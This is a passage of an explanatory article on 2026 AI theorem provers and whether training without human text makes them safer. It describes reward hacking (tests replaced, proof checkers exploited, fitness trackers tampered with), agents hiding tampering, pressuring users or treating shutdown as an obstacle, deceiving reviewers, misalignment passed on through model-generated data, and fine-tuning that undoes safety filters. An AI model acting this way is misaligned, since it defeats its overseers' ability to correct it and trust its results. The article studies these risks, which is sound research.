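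Sutherland published his own record of the checks. All 175,187 files passed, and the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Checking a long proof in ordinary language takes much longer. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it with colleagues months earlier, and Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it.

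One of the October manuscripts claims that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. With the new proof, this follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim is true. But the manuscript's own argument could still be wrong, like the false proof about p(x).

| Claim in 2026 | Lean proof | Independent checks by the end of November | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's ten results, summer | All ten | Other models repeated at least one | Cost of failed attempts |
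| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | Yes | Paper and Lean proof differ in at least two places | Correctness of the paper, the prize |
| 372 groups of results, 6 October | About 42% of main results | 3 manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised | Most unformalized proofs; prompts and failures unpublished |
| Local smoothing, 26 October | Yes | Open to any reader | Explanation by experts |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | Yes | Expert group at work | Consequences for algorithms |
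| Yang–Mills existence, 26 October | Yes | Five physicists satisfied, Woit disagrees | Whether it meets the prize conditions |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Yes | Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland | Full explanation for human readers, the prize |

### Does human text set a limit?

The 2026 results are the best evidence so far on whether training on human-written mathematics limits a prover to what people already know, and they are mixed.

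The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. A prover trained without human text would have had to reinvent Balaban's methods, so reading the literature probably helped a great deal. But Witten sees no comparable earlier work on the second half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If he is right, this model still depends on people to develop the first methods in a subject.

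However, training on human text evidently doesn't prevent a model from contradicting that text. Most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assume it, so a network that could only repeat the opinions in its training text would have assumed it too. Astra's ten results also include a disproof of Connes's longstanding rigidity conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis should be more informative once people understand Alpöge's proof. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant fields. It's too early to say whether the proof contains either.

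### Why the record doesn't isolate the data

The systems differ in too many ways for their results to show how much human text helps. AlphaProof's network is far larger than AlphaGeometry's, and OpenAI has not even named the model behind the October results. That model was presumably trained first on human text, as other general language models are, but there is no public account of which text or how much.

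Computing power varies just as widely, even between results from one company. Astra's ten solutions cost about $200 each in tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which is thousands of times as much for one problem. Minimo's run was tiny by comparison, so nobody can tell whether its method would fail at a larger scale or has just had very little funding.

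Reinforcement learning (RL) is another confound. It trains general models on mathematics they generate themselves, so human text can't explain everything these models can do. OpenAI's researchers credited their 2025 Olympiad result to new RL methods and longer thinking. Most of the small model Limite's contest score also came from training after pretraining.

People also contributed directly to some results. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he played a larger part earlier. Human contributions to the Navier–Stokes proof are disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were also working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The two men have since announced a stronger result.

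After the 2025 Olympiad, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked how OpenAI's new model differed from earlier ones, what each problem had cost, and whether the model's training text was raw or processed. OpenAI did not answer at the time, and in October 2026 it withheld the prompts as well. Without this information, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the text from the effects of later training and computing power.

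The AlphaGeometry2 paper comes closer to a controlled comparison. In it, pretraining on human mathematics gave a network only a temporary advantage over one trained from scratch. But the pretrained network also got more computing power, and the result may not carry over from geometry to number theory or analysis.

### An experiment that could settle it

A proper test would fix the total computing power and change only the source of the data. Three provers could share the same network design, the same version of Lean and the same search program:

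- One would spend part of its budget on pretraining with a human-written corpus and the rest on RL in Lean.
- One would start from random weights, with Mathlib's definitions but none of its proofs, and spend everything on posing and proving its own conjectures.
- One would replace the human corpus with an equal amount of engine-generated data and then go through the same RL.

The engine-trained prover is needed because any orderly material may help a network early in training, even if it contains no human mathematics. If this prover did as well as the one trained on human text, the particular ideas in that text would matter less than they seem to.

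The budgets would have to include the computation used to make the data, which was large for both AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof. All three provers would also need the same rules about which lemmas they may cite. Otherwise, one of them could use library lemmas to draw on human mathematics that was excluded from its training.

The test problems should be new and cover many fields, and each prover should get the same number of attempts. Some problems could come from random samplers, to avoid favouring the questions that people like to ask. The researchers should also repeat the comparison at several computing budgets, because the prover that does better may change with the budget, as it did in DeepMind's Go experiment. If the gap between the provers closed as the budget grew, more computing power would be able to make up for the lack of human text. If the gap stayed the same or widened, human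 text would be providing something that self-generated data does not, at least within those budgets.

NanoProof's low cost suggests that a small version of the test is affordable. But a small test might not show the self-taught prover overtaking the others, because that might happen only at a far larger budget.

### Three meanings of "further"

Self-generated data far exceeds human-written data in number of examples, but that number is a poor guide to a prover's ability. TongGeometry's generator alone found 6.7 billion geometry problems, while Mathlib has about 285,000 theorems and AlphaProof's developers started from about 1 million human problems. Judging by the Riemann proof and Tau Ceti, machines now write most new Lean code too. Yet InternGeometry succeeded with only 13,000 examples.

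Systems that started from human text have worked in far more fields of mathematics than those that did not. Provers trained without human text have worked in plane geometry, integer sequences and a few elementary systems of axioms. For each of these, people had to supply a language and, except with Minimo, a strong symbolic program for that field. The October manuscripts cover most of mathematics, and OpenAI's model did not need a separate engine for each subject. Even if many of the unformalized proofs turn out to be wrong, the 127 problems that had Lean proofs on the first day span far more of mathematics than any prover trained without human text has attempted.

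It is less clear which source has helped provers solve harder problems. In olympiad geometry, networks trained from scratch on engine-generated theorems did about as well as pretrained ones. Elsewhere, the hardest results come from general models that were almost certainly trained on human text first and then on a great deal of model-generated reasoning. The record doesn't show that either source alone could have produced those results.

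## Does a prover that has never read human text know less that could do harm?

The general models that now lead in mathematics were also trained on a great deal of text about people, including how they argue and which mistakes they make, and presumably on text about viruses, explosives and computer break-ins. A prover trained only on engine-generated geometry has learned none of this, so it seems safer. How much safer depends on whether the danger comes from what a system has learned or from what it can output.

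### The case for ignorance about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) want more research on designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that avoid human models. AGI is a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work. They use "human models" to mean any representation of what people want, approve of or tend to do.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that reviewers can better trust their judgment of a system's work if the system knows nothing about people. Suppose an AGI designs transit systems for invented cities, and the designs look good to reviewers. Such a system couldn't have aimed for the reviewers' approval, so a design that looks good probably is good. A system that models its reviewers may have produced designs that merely suit them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this second system to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

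Informal proofs could be much less reliable if the system writing them has learned which mistakes referees overlook. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system writes 100 proofs, half of them wrong, and a referee catches 90% of the wrong ones. The referee accepts 50 right proofs and 5 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted proofs are right. If the system has learned what referees overlook, the referee might catch only 20% of the wrong proofs and accept the other 40, so only 56% of the accepted proofs would be right.

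A prover that has never read human text could still produce outputs that mislead its developers, because developers who keep repairing a system until its outputs look good are also selecting for outputs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system, not continually within it.

Their other main argument is that knowledge of people makes bugs more dangerous. A malfunctioning system could hide its activity or manipulate its operators much more easily if it understood human psychology. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, a puzzle solver would just fail at puzzles, but a system built to satisfy human wishes would work against them. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer.

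The argument about checking is weaker for Lean, because knowing psychology doesn't help a prover get a false proof past the kernel. The argument still applies where people are the judges, such as when they decide whether a formal statement has the intended meaning. It also applies to DeepSeekMath-V2. Its grader learned to predict experts' marks, which makes it a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and its prover learned to write proofs that the grader scores highly.

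### STEM AI

Under a 2020 proposal called STEM AI, a developer would train a powerful model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer would then use transparency tools, which examine a network's inner workings, to confirm that the model never reasons about anything outside these fields. Without detailed models of human behaviour, the system should be much less able to trick anyone.

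The proposal also listed several objections. Almost any goal gives a very capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so a sufficiently advanced STEM AI could still come into conflict with people. The plan therefore depends on preventing such goals from forming. Keeping the system ignorant of people might make this easier but wouldn't guarantee it. A model that works only on abstract problems could also build a second model that works on other things. If its task were to find the best learning algorithm, for instance, it would have to create learners, which might not be limited to abstract problems.

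STEM AI also differs from a prover without human data because its subjects could include biology and chemistry. It might therefore know a lot about pathogens while knowing nothing about persuasion. Another difference is that people could have written all of its problems, since the plan restricts the subject matter of the training data but not who writes it.

### What existing provers have read

AlphaGeometry fits Kumar and Garrabrant's argument almost perfectly. Its network's vocabulary has no word for a person, and its task gives it no reason to represent one. If its developers had reversed the sign of its training objective, it would have suggested useless points. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. AlphaGeometry's set of constructions shows that mathematicians are interested in centroids, for example, but it's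 hard to see how a system could use that knowledge to deceive anyone.

Minimo, which started from axioms and random weights, is similar, but some of AlphaGeometry2's networks began as Gemini models. Training on self-generated data doesn't erase what a model learned earlier from human text, so the argument doesn't cover those networks or Absolute Zero's models.

The argument applies only partly to AlphaProof. Most of its pretraining text and code isn't about people, but the data presumably includes word problems about shoppers and travellers, as well as comments that programmers wrote for one another. Even if AlphaProof's own network had been trained only on Lean, the complete system would still have relied on Gemini, a general language model.

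A more speculative objection is that a very capable system could work out what its developers had withheld, because its own code and the problems it receives would contain clues about the people who made them. AlphaGeometry can't read its code, so this objection is about future systems. It suggests that keeping a system ignorant may protect less as the system becomes more capable.

### The origin of the data and the breadth of the outputs

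AlphaGeometry has both engine-generated data and narrow outputs, so its harmlessness doesn't show which of the two matters. The table separates them.

| | Narrow outputs | Broad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written data** | AlphaProof's network, which suggests Lean tactics | General models such as Claude and ChatGPT |
| **Engine-generated data** | AlphaGeometry's network, which suggests points | No leading prover; an agent that learned only in computer-generated virtual worlds would belong here |

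AlphaProof's and AlphaGeometry's networks were trained on very different data, but neither could manipulate anyone through the outputs its developers allow. A general model can write a persuasive email, but AlphaProof's search would discard one because it isn't a valid tactic. The immediate safety of existing provers comes mostly from their narrow outputs. But Lean is also a programming language, so AlphaProof's safety depends on which commands its developers let it run.

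The origin of the training data matters more when a restriction on outputs fails. Someone who obtained AlphaProof's weights could fine-tune the network to write ordinary programs, using what it had learned from public code. Someone with AlphaGeometry's weights would have to teach the network language from scratch, which is probably little easier than training a new network.

Engine-generated data is a weaker safeguard when a system has broad outputs. Kumar and Garrabrant think an agent trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. But such an agent could start learning about people as soon as it had contact with them.

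The subject of the data also matters more than who or what produced it. A network trained only on the tactics in Mathlib would learn nothing about people, even though people wrote them. A network trained on simulated chemical reactions could learn to design poisons without any human text. Leaving out human text reliably excludes knowledge of people, but it doesn't exclude every dangerous kind of knowledge. Even pure mathematics can be dangerous, because much of the encryption that protects messages and payments depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A prover trained without human text could still find a fast method of factoring, which would break that encryption.

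### Does withheld knowledge stay withheld?

Developers can't easily train a general model without human text, but they can leave out particular subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject left out of its training data. They chose biology related to biological weapons and measured the model's knowledge with questions harmless in themselves, such as which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently.

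*Deep Ignorance* describes several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data. For the others, a language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of those in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier, which kept the ones that seemed harmless, so only 5.0% of the documents in that phase were removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

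A model can beat chance on the standard test for this knowledge without having any of it. Each question has four answers, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test that measures the probability a model assigns to each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

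O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtering held up much better than safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of those topics.

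The attack was small, using about 0.06% as much text as the original training and taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power, because the biology documents and questions they used belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing information is the only reason for the slow recovery, since leaving documents out of training doesn't determine how quickly a model can learn their subject later.

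A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models performed well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A general prover that can search the web would have the same weakness. AlphaGeometry wouldn't, because it can't read an abstract. Its protection comes from its narrow inputs as well as its training data.

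Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one filter caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted, and it discarded more than 8% of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A geometry engine doesn't need a filter because its rules can't produce text about viruses.

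Knowledge of people would probably be the hardest kind to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Information about how people think is spread across almost all human writing, including any textbook that warns students about a common mistake. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing it would require removing most of the corpus. Training a prover only on engine-generated data would then keep out knowledge that no filter could remove.

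### Traits that spread through model-generated data

A developer might try to get the same protection by replacing human text with model-generated mathematics. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, is a reason to doubt that this would work. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) summarize the main findings in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. A "student" model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred them. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, meaning one that tends to give harmful answers.

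Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a similar procedure:

1. Instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except such numbers.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction.
4. Ask this student about its favourite animal.

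In one version of the experiment, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Askin and colleagues tested how well mathematics transmits harmful behaviour between models. They trained teacher models to give harmful responses about medicine or sport, then had them solve 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained student models that started from the same base model on these solutions, and measured how often each model's answers were both harmful and coherent.

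| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.7% |
| Teachers | 83.3% |
| Students trained on the teachers' mathematics | 25.6% |
| Students trained on the teachers' answers to broader questions | 57.6% |

Training on mathematics passed on less of the behaviour than training on broader questions did, even with over six times as many examples, but it still nearly quadrupled the base rate.

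In another experiment, the students trained on MATH's reference solutions, which no teacher had written. At each token, they learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. They still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time. So training on text that a misaligned model didn't write can still be unsafe if that model supplies the training signal.

Some algebra shows how unrelated data can transmit a trait. Suppose a network with weights θ produces the output f(θ) for some input. The teacher is the same network after a small change δ to its weights, which gave it the trait. Its output is then approximately f(θ) + Jδ, where the matrix J measures how the output responds to each weight. A student that starts from θ and learns to match the teacher takes a first step proportional to JᵀJδ. The inner product of this step with δ is

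δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. If it is positive, the student has moved partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the input was about. With different starting weights, the student has a different J and this guarantee disappears. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, note that the explanation by Cloud and colleagues likewise requires teacher and student to start from the same weights.

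*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides some support for this account. Adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer, which suggests that the signal depends partly on accidental connections in the network and not on what the data means.

AlphaGeometry's theorems come from a symbolic engine, which has no weights or preferences and shares no starting point with the network trained on its output. The theorems depend only on fixed rules and random choices, so they can't contain a trait from another network. A network that trains on them can still have traits from earlier training, and AlphaGeometry2's pretrained networks would have kept any they already had.

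AlphaProof and STP are more exposed because they train on their own proofs, so the teacher and the student are versions of the same network. Checking the proofs in Lean wouldn't necessarily help, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs and a network's choice among them could pass on its traits. But self-training can only pass on traits the network already has, and none of these experiments used Lean proofs.

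Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues observed it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when they changed the general instructions at the start of the prompt. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results for mathematics may not hold for full training. But Jürß and Liò describe experiments that shared starting weights can't explain, in which biases spread between different families of models even after filtering had removed every explicit mention of them.

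### A prover too safe to be useful?

The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, a thought experiment named after the standard axioms of set theory, is an extreme case of restricting an AI's output. People choose a theorem in advance, and a superintelligent, possibly hostile machine searches for a proof in a sealed environment. A simple verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. The operators then destroy the verifier, and nobody ever sees the proof.

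This design limits the machine to a single bit per answer, which leaves almost no room for persuasion even if the machine has read everything people ever wrote. An answer of 1 is trustworthy because the verifier has checked a proof, but an answer of 0 is less informative because the machine may have found a proof and withheld it. Over 20 provable theorems, it could produce any of 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of answers, so repeated use would give it some influence over what people learn.

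The objection is that such an oracle would do little about wider risks. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI system that someone else builds. AI safety researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, because most of their work is finding the right statement. The oracle could suggest statements itself, such as a design for a safe AI system and a theorem about it. But it would then have many more ways to influence people, and the original reason for trusting it would be gone.

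Kumar and Garrabrant raise a similar problem, with theorem proving as one of their examples. They say it isn't obvious how access to a superintelligent system that lacks human values would lead to a good future. Somebody would have to specify each useful task precisely, without help from a system that understands what people want. STEM AI also can't help make other AI systems safe for people, because its own safety depends on not modeling people. It might increase the danger by speeding up technology that makes powerful AI easier to build.

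Some protective work consists of proving precise statements, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. Engineers have to state the property themselves, but a prover with no knowledge of people could then do the hard part, which is finding the proof. This helps only with properties that engineers have thought to ask for and can state.

Supporters of STEM AI can also reply that its direct benefits might be enormous. Advances in fields like protein folding could help cure major illnesses, and the resulting wealth or strategic advantage could support work on making other AI systems safe.

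The objection also sets a very high standard by requiring a prover to protect the world from other AI systems. A mathematician who wants a proof only needs a tool that is good enough for the job and less dangerous than the alternatives. In olympiad geometry, networks trained without any human text already meet this lower standard. In most other fields, no such prover comes close to the general models, so a developer would have to give up a great deal of ability for the extra safety.

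Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, not just whether it is. Explaining a proof well requires a model of what human readers already know. A developer could use a prover that has never read human text to find the formal proof and a general model to explain it. Lean's check would still guarantee the theorem, but readers would again depend on a system with extensive knowledge of people for the explanation.

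## Does removing human data make a prover's aims and reasoning easier to trust?

A system that knows nothing about people can still work towards results its developers didn't intend. Here, a system has an aim if its behaviour consistently tends towards some result, such as a finished proof or a high score. Researchers disagree about where bad aims come from. Training on engine-generated data should prevent them if models pick them up from human text, but a prover trained without human text could still develop them if they come from optimizing for a reward.

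Trust also depends on whether people can follow a system's reasoning. Human text may help with this, because a model trained on it can reason in words that people understand.

### Stories about hostile machines

Human writing about AI includes novels in which machines turn on their makers and research papers about systems that deceive their developers. A language model trained to predict this text may, when told that it is an AI assistant, predict that the assistant will act like those systems, and so act that way itself. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

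*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four language models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed in its coverage of AI. The first was trained on ordinary text, mostly web pages. For the second, a filter removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as the computer HAL 9000. This dropped 9.3% of the documents in the main training phase. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

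The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, interviews and textbooks about AI safety. In one, the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it appear to follow the specification while being loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article-based scenarios but not those in the textbook-based ones, so the textbook-based scenarios tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

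| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI clearly reduced misaligned answers, so ordinary human text does seem to contribute to them. But the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and choosing at random between the two options would give 50%. It was therefore close to having no overall preference, which is far from having a hostile aim. The extra examples of bad behaviour raised the rate only to 51% and had no effect on the textbook scenarios.

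Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data had hardly any examples of an AI facing a high-stakes decision, whereas many of the added documents described an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. A prover trained only on geometry would have no examples to imitate at all, good or bad.

Six language models wrote the roughly 15 million synthetic documents, so both the most helpful and the most harmful additions were model-generated. In this experiment, the documents' content mattered more than whether a person had written them. Replacing human text with model-generated text wouldn't remove the problem if the new text contained the same stories.

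The difference remained after all four models went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour that it has already learned to recognize.

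Developers who build provers on general models could use this method with little extra training, because the good examples still worked when added late in pretraining. Adding them only in the last 1% led to 15.2% misaligned choices after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The model given them late also scored 36% on a set of school mathematics problems, about the same as the 35% of the model trained on ordinary text, while the model given them throughout scored 30%. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced graphics processor, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

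Choosing between two written answers is also a weak test of what a system would do if it could act. The later training included no RL on problems with checkable answers, so the experiment can't show whether good examples would still protect a model after a long period of such RL.

### Rewards that miss their target

The rival explanation doesn't depend on human text. RL makes whatever earns reward more likely, and a reward is only a measurement of what the developers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measurement without achieving the purpose behind it. In a well-known example, an agent playing a boat-racing game scored points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Similarly, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may be able to replace the tests with ones that always pass. An agent can find such strategies by trial and error, without reading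 about cheating.

A Lean prover could likewise earn reward by exploiting a flaw in its checking software. Lean's kernel is small and well tested, but a training system also needs programs that run the kernel and record the result, and any of these can contain mistakes. AlphaGeometry's engine has accepted a solution with an unproved assumption. The mistake affected only that solution because AlphaGeometry doesn't learn from its own attempts. A prover that does would train on the false success and learn to repeat it.

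It matters whether such a habit would stay inside mathematics. A language model trained on one narrow kind of unsafe example can become misaligned in many other situations, a finding known as emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining did not prevent this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can either reduce or increase harmful behaviour during RL, depending on the design of the training environment.

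This kind of spread is a problem mainly for general models, since AlphaGeometry's network can only propose points. A general model that learned to exploit a proof checker could also write programs and talk to people. If both explanations of bad aims are partly right, both apply to such a model, because it was trained on the stories and with RL.

### The dispute over learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want future AI systems to depend much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, profits, energy use or a person's heart rate.

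An agent that pursued one such measurement would be hard to direct, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would observe the user and the environment, and combine several measurements into one reward. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one learning Spanish. The user could also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. A small amount of human data would then guide a large amount of independent learning.

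Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give RL agents safe aims, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but he thinks the proposed reward would produce dangerous agents. He objects that an agent could raise every one of these measurements in ways nobody wants. It could fasten the step counter to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise, or bribe the Spanish examiner.

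Changing how the scores are combined doesn't help if every combination has this weakness. As a simplified example, suppose the reward is a weighted average of a score for steps and a score for sleep, each out of 10. Honest coaching gets 7 for steps and 8 for sleep, while tampering with the tracker gets 10 for both, so tampering earns a higher reward whatever the weights.

| Weight on steps | Weight on sleep | Reward for honest coaching | Reward for tampering |
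|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

No choice of weights makes honest coaching the better strategy. A user who noticed the tampering would object, and the network could then penalize it. But the agent then has a reason to hide the tampering or pressure the user, because the user's feedback is now another measurement it can influence.

Byrnes quotes a DeepMind podcast in which Silver discussed the problem using the standard example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. Silver suggested that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, it would notice people's distress and change course. He also said he didn't claim to have the answers and that the subject needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness could earn that reward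 by forcing people to produce them.

Developers already deal with reward hacking by watching what an agent does, switching it off and correcting the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for a while, and in the discussion below his article he predicts that AI companies will be able to correct the flagrant lying and cheating of 2025's reasoning models in much the same way. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle to its goals. Such an agent could behave well until its developers could no longer stop it. One reader objected that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, in which case they would already have the tools to make those agents safe.

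### What imitation contributes

Byrnes also gives a reason to think that human text makes models safer. Suppose an agent sees a man waiting in a queue for ice cream. An agent that learns only from rewards finds out that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives it no reason to respect queues when it could push in. A language model, however, is pretrained to do what it observes. If people in its training text usually wait their turn, the model will usually write as someone who waits their turn, so it picks up ordinary decency. An agent trained without human text would have to get that decency from somewhere else, and Byrnes doesn't know of a reward that would teach it.

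The results of *Alignment Pretraining* fit the first part of this argument, since the models' choices reflected the text they were trained on. They also show that imitation isn't always an advantage, because the model made better choices when trained on less text about AI. Byrnes bases the rest of his case on reasoning about agents much more capable than any he could test. In his follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that reward hacking will return as a serious problem because developers have to write rewards in code, which expresses intentions less flexibly than ordinary language.

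Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company built around learning from experience. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe its planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as having no pretraining and imitating nobody. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it has since recruited four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues and remains committed to RL.

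In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, a useful shortcut that will run out, and self-taught systems to a renewable fuel. To address safety, he proposes training agents in simulations, where researchers can see how they treat other agents, including less intelligent ones. Ravi Mhatre, an investor, says Silver believes his approach may produce better-aligned AI because it relies less on learning from human behaviour.

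Watching agents in a simulation would catch many problems early, at no risk to anyone outside it. It is probably good evidence of how weak agents will behave, but worse evidence for the very capable agents Silver hopes to build, because an agent that could tell it was in a simulation might behave well only there. Silver was unwilling to describe the simulations to WIRED in detail, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard they would be to recognize. Mhatre's claim also assumes that human behaviour is the main source of bad aims, which is the point in dispute.

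Most of this dispute doesn't apply to existing provers, whichever data they learn from. AlphaProof is rewarded for short proofs that Lean accepts, and its only actions are tactics, so it can't raise its reward by pressuring a user or shaking a step counter. Its developers can still reward the wrong thing if a problem is mistranslated or the software has a fault, but the gap between what they measure and what they want is far smaller than for a goal like "improve my fitness".

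Byrnes describes a second way an agent's aims can go wrong, which also does little harm in a prover. Many agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the actual reward in unfamiliar situations. For example, people refuse an addictive drug that they would find rewarding. A wrong estimate of the steps left in a proof only makes AlphaProof waste time on a bad branch, but a wrong estimate could lead an agent with access to the outside world to choose a harmful plan, and it might learn from the result too late.

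### Which proofs can people read?

AlphaGeometry learned without human proofs, but people can follow the proofs it writes because each step states a familiar kind of fact and cites the earlier facts that imply it. A solution with more than a hundred steps is tiring to read, but a reader who knows school geometry could check it.

The proofs are readable because people wrote the engine's rules and named its concepts. Wu's method, which uses no training data, produces unreadable algebra. A proof's readability therefore depends much more on its language and the size of its steps than on what the prover learned from.

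Lean proofs vary more in how easy they are to follow. A reader can place the cursor after any tactic and see what is known and what remains to be shown, which is more help than a textbook gives. But one tactic can run a program that does hundreds of small steps, and the reader may learn only that it worked. Length can also make a proof impractical to read. At five seconds a line, one person would need nearly 12 years of full-time work to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

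Mathlib makes Lean proofs easier to read because mathematicians can understand a step more easily when it cites a well-known theorem by name. Minimo has no library to cite, so if it went much further, it would probably have to invent lemmas. A person would then have to work out what each new lemma meant and why it was useful, without a textbook to help.

### Reasoning in words

Most leading general models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can contain guesses, abandoned approaches and remarks about the task that don't appear in a finished proof. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of cheating or deception. A model's monitorability is how well this works on that model.

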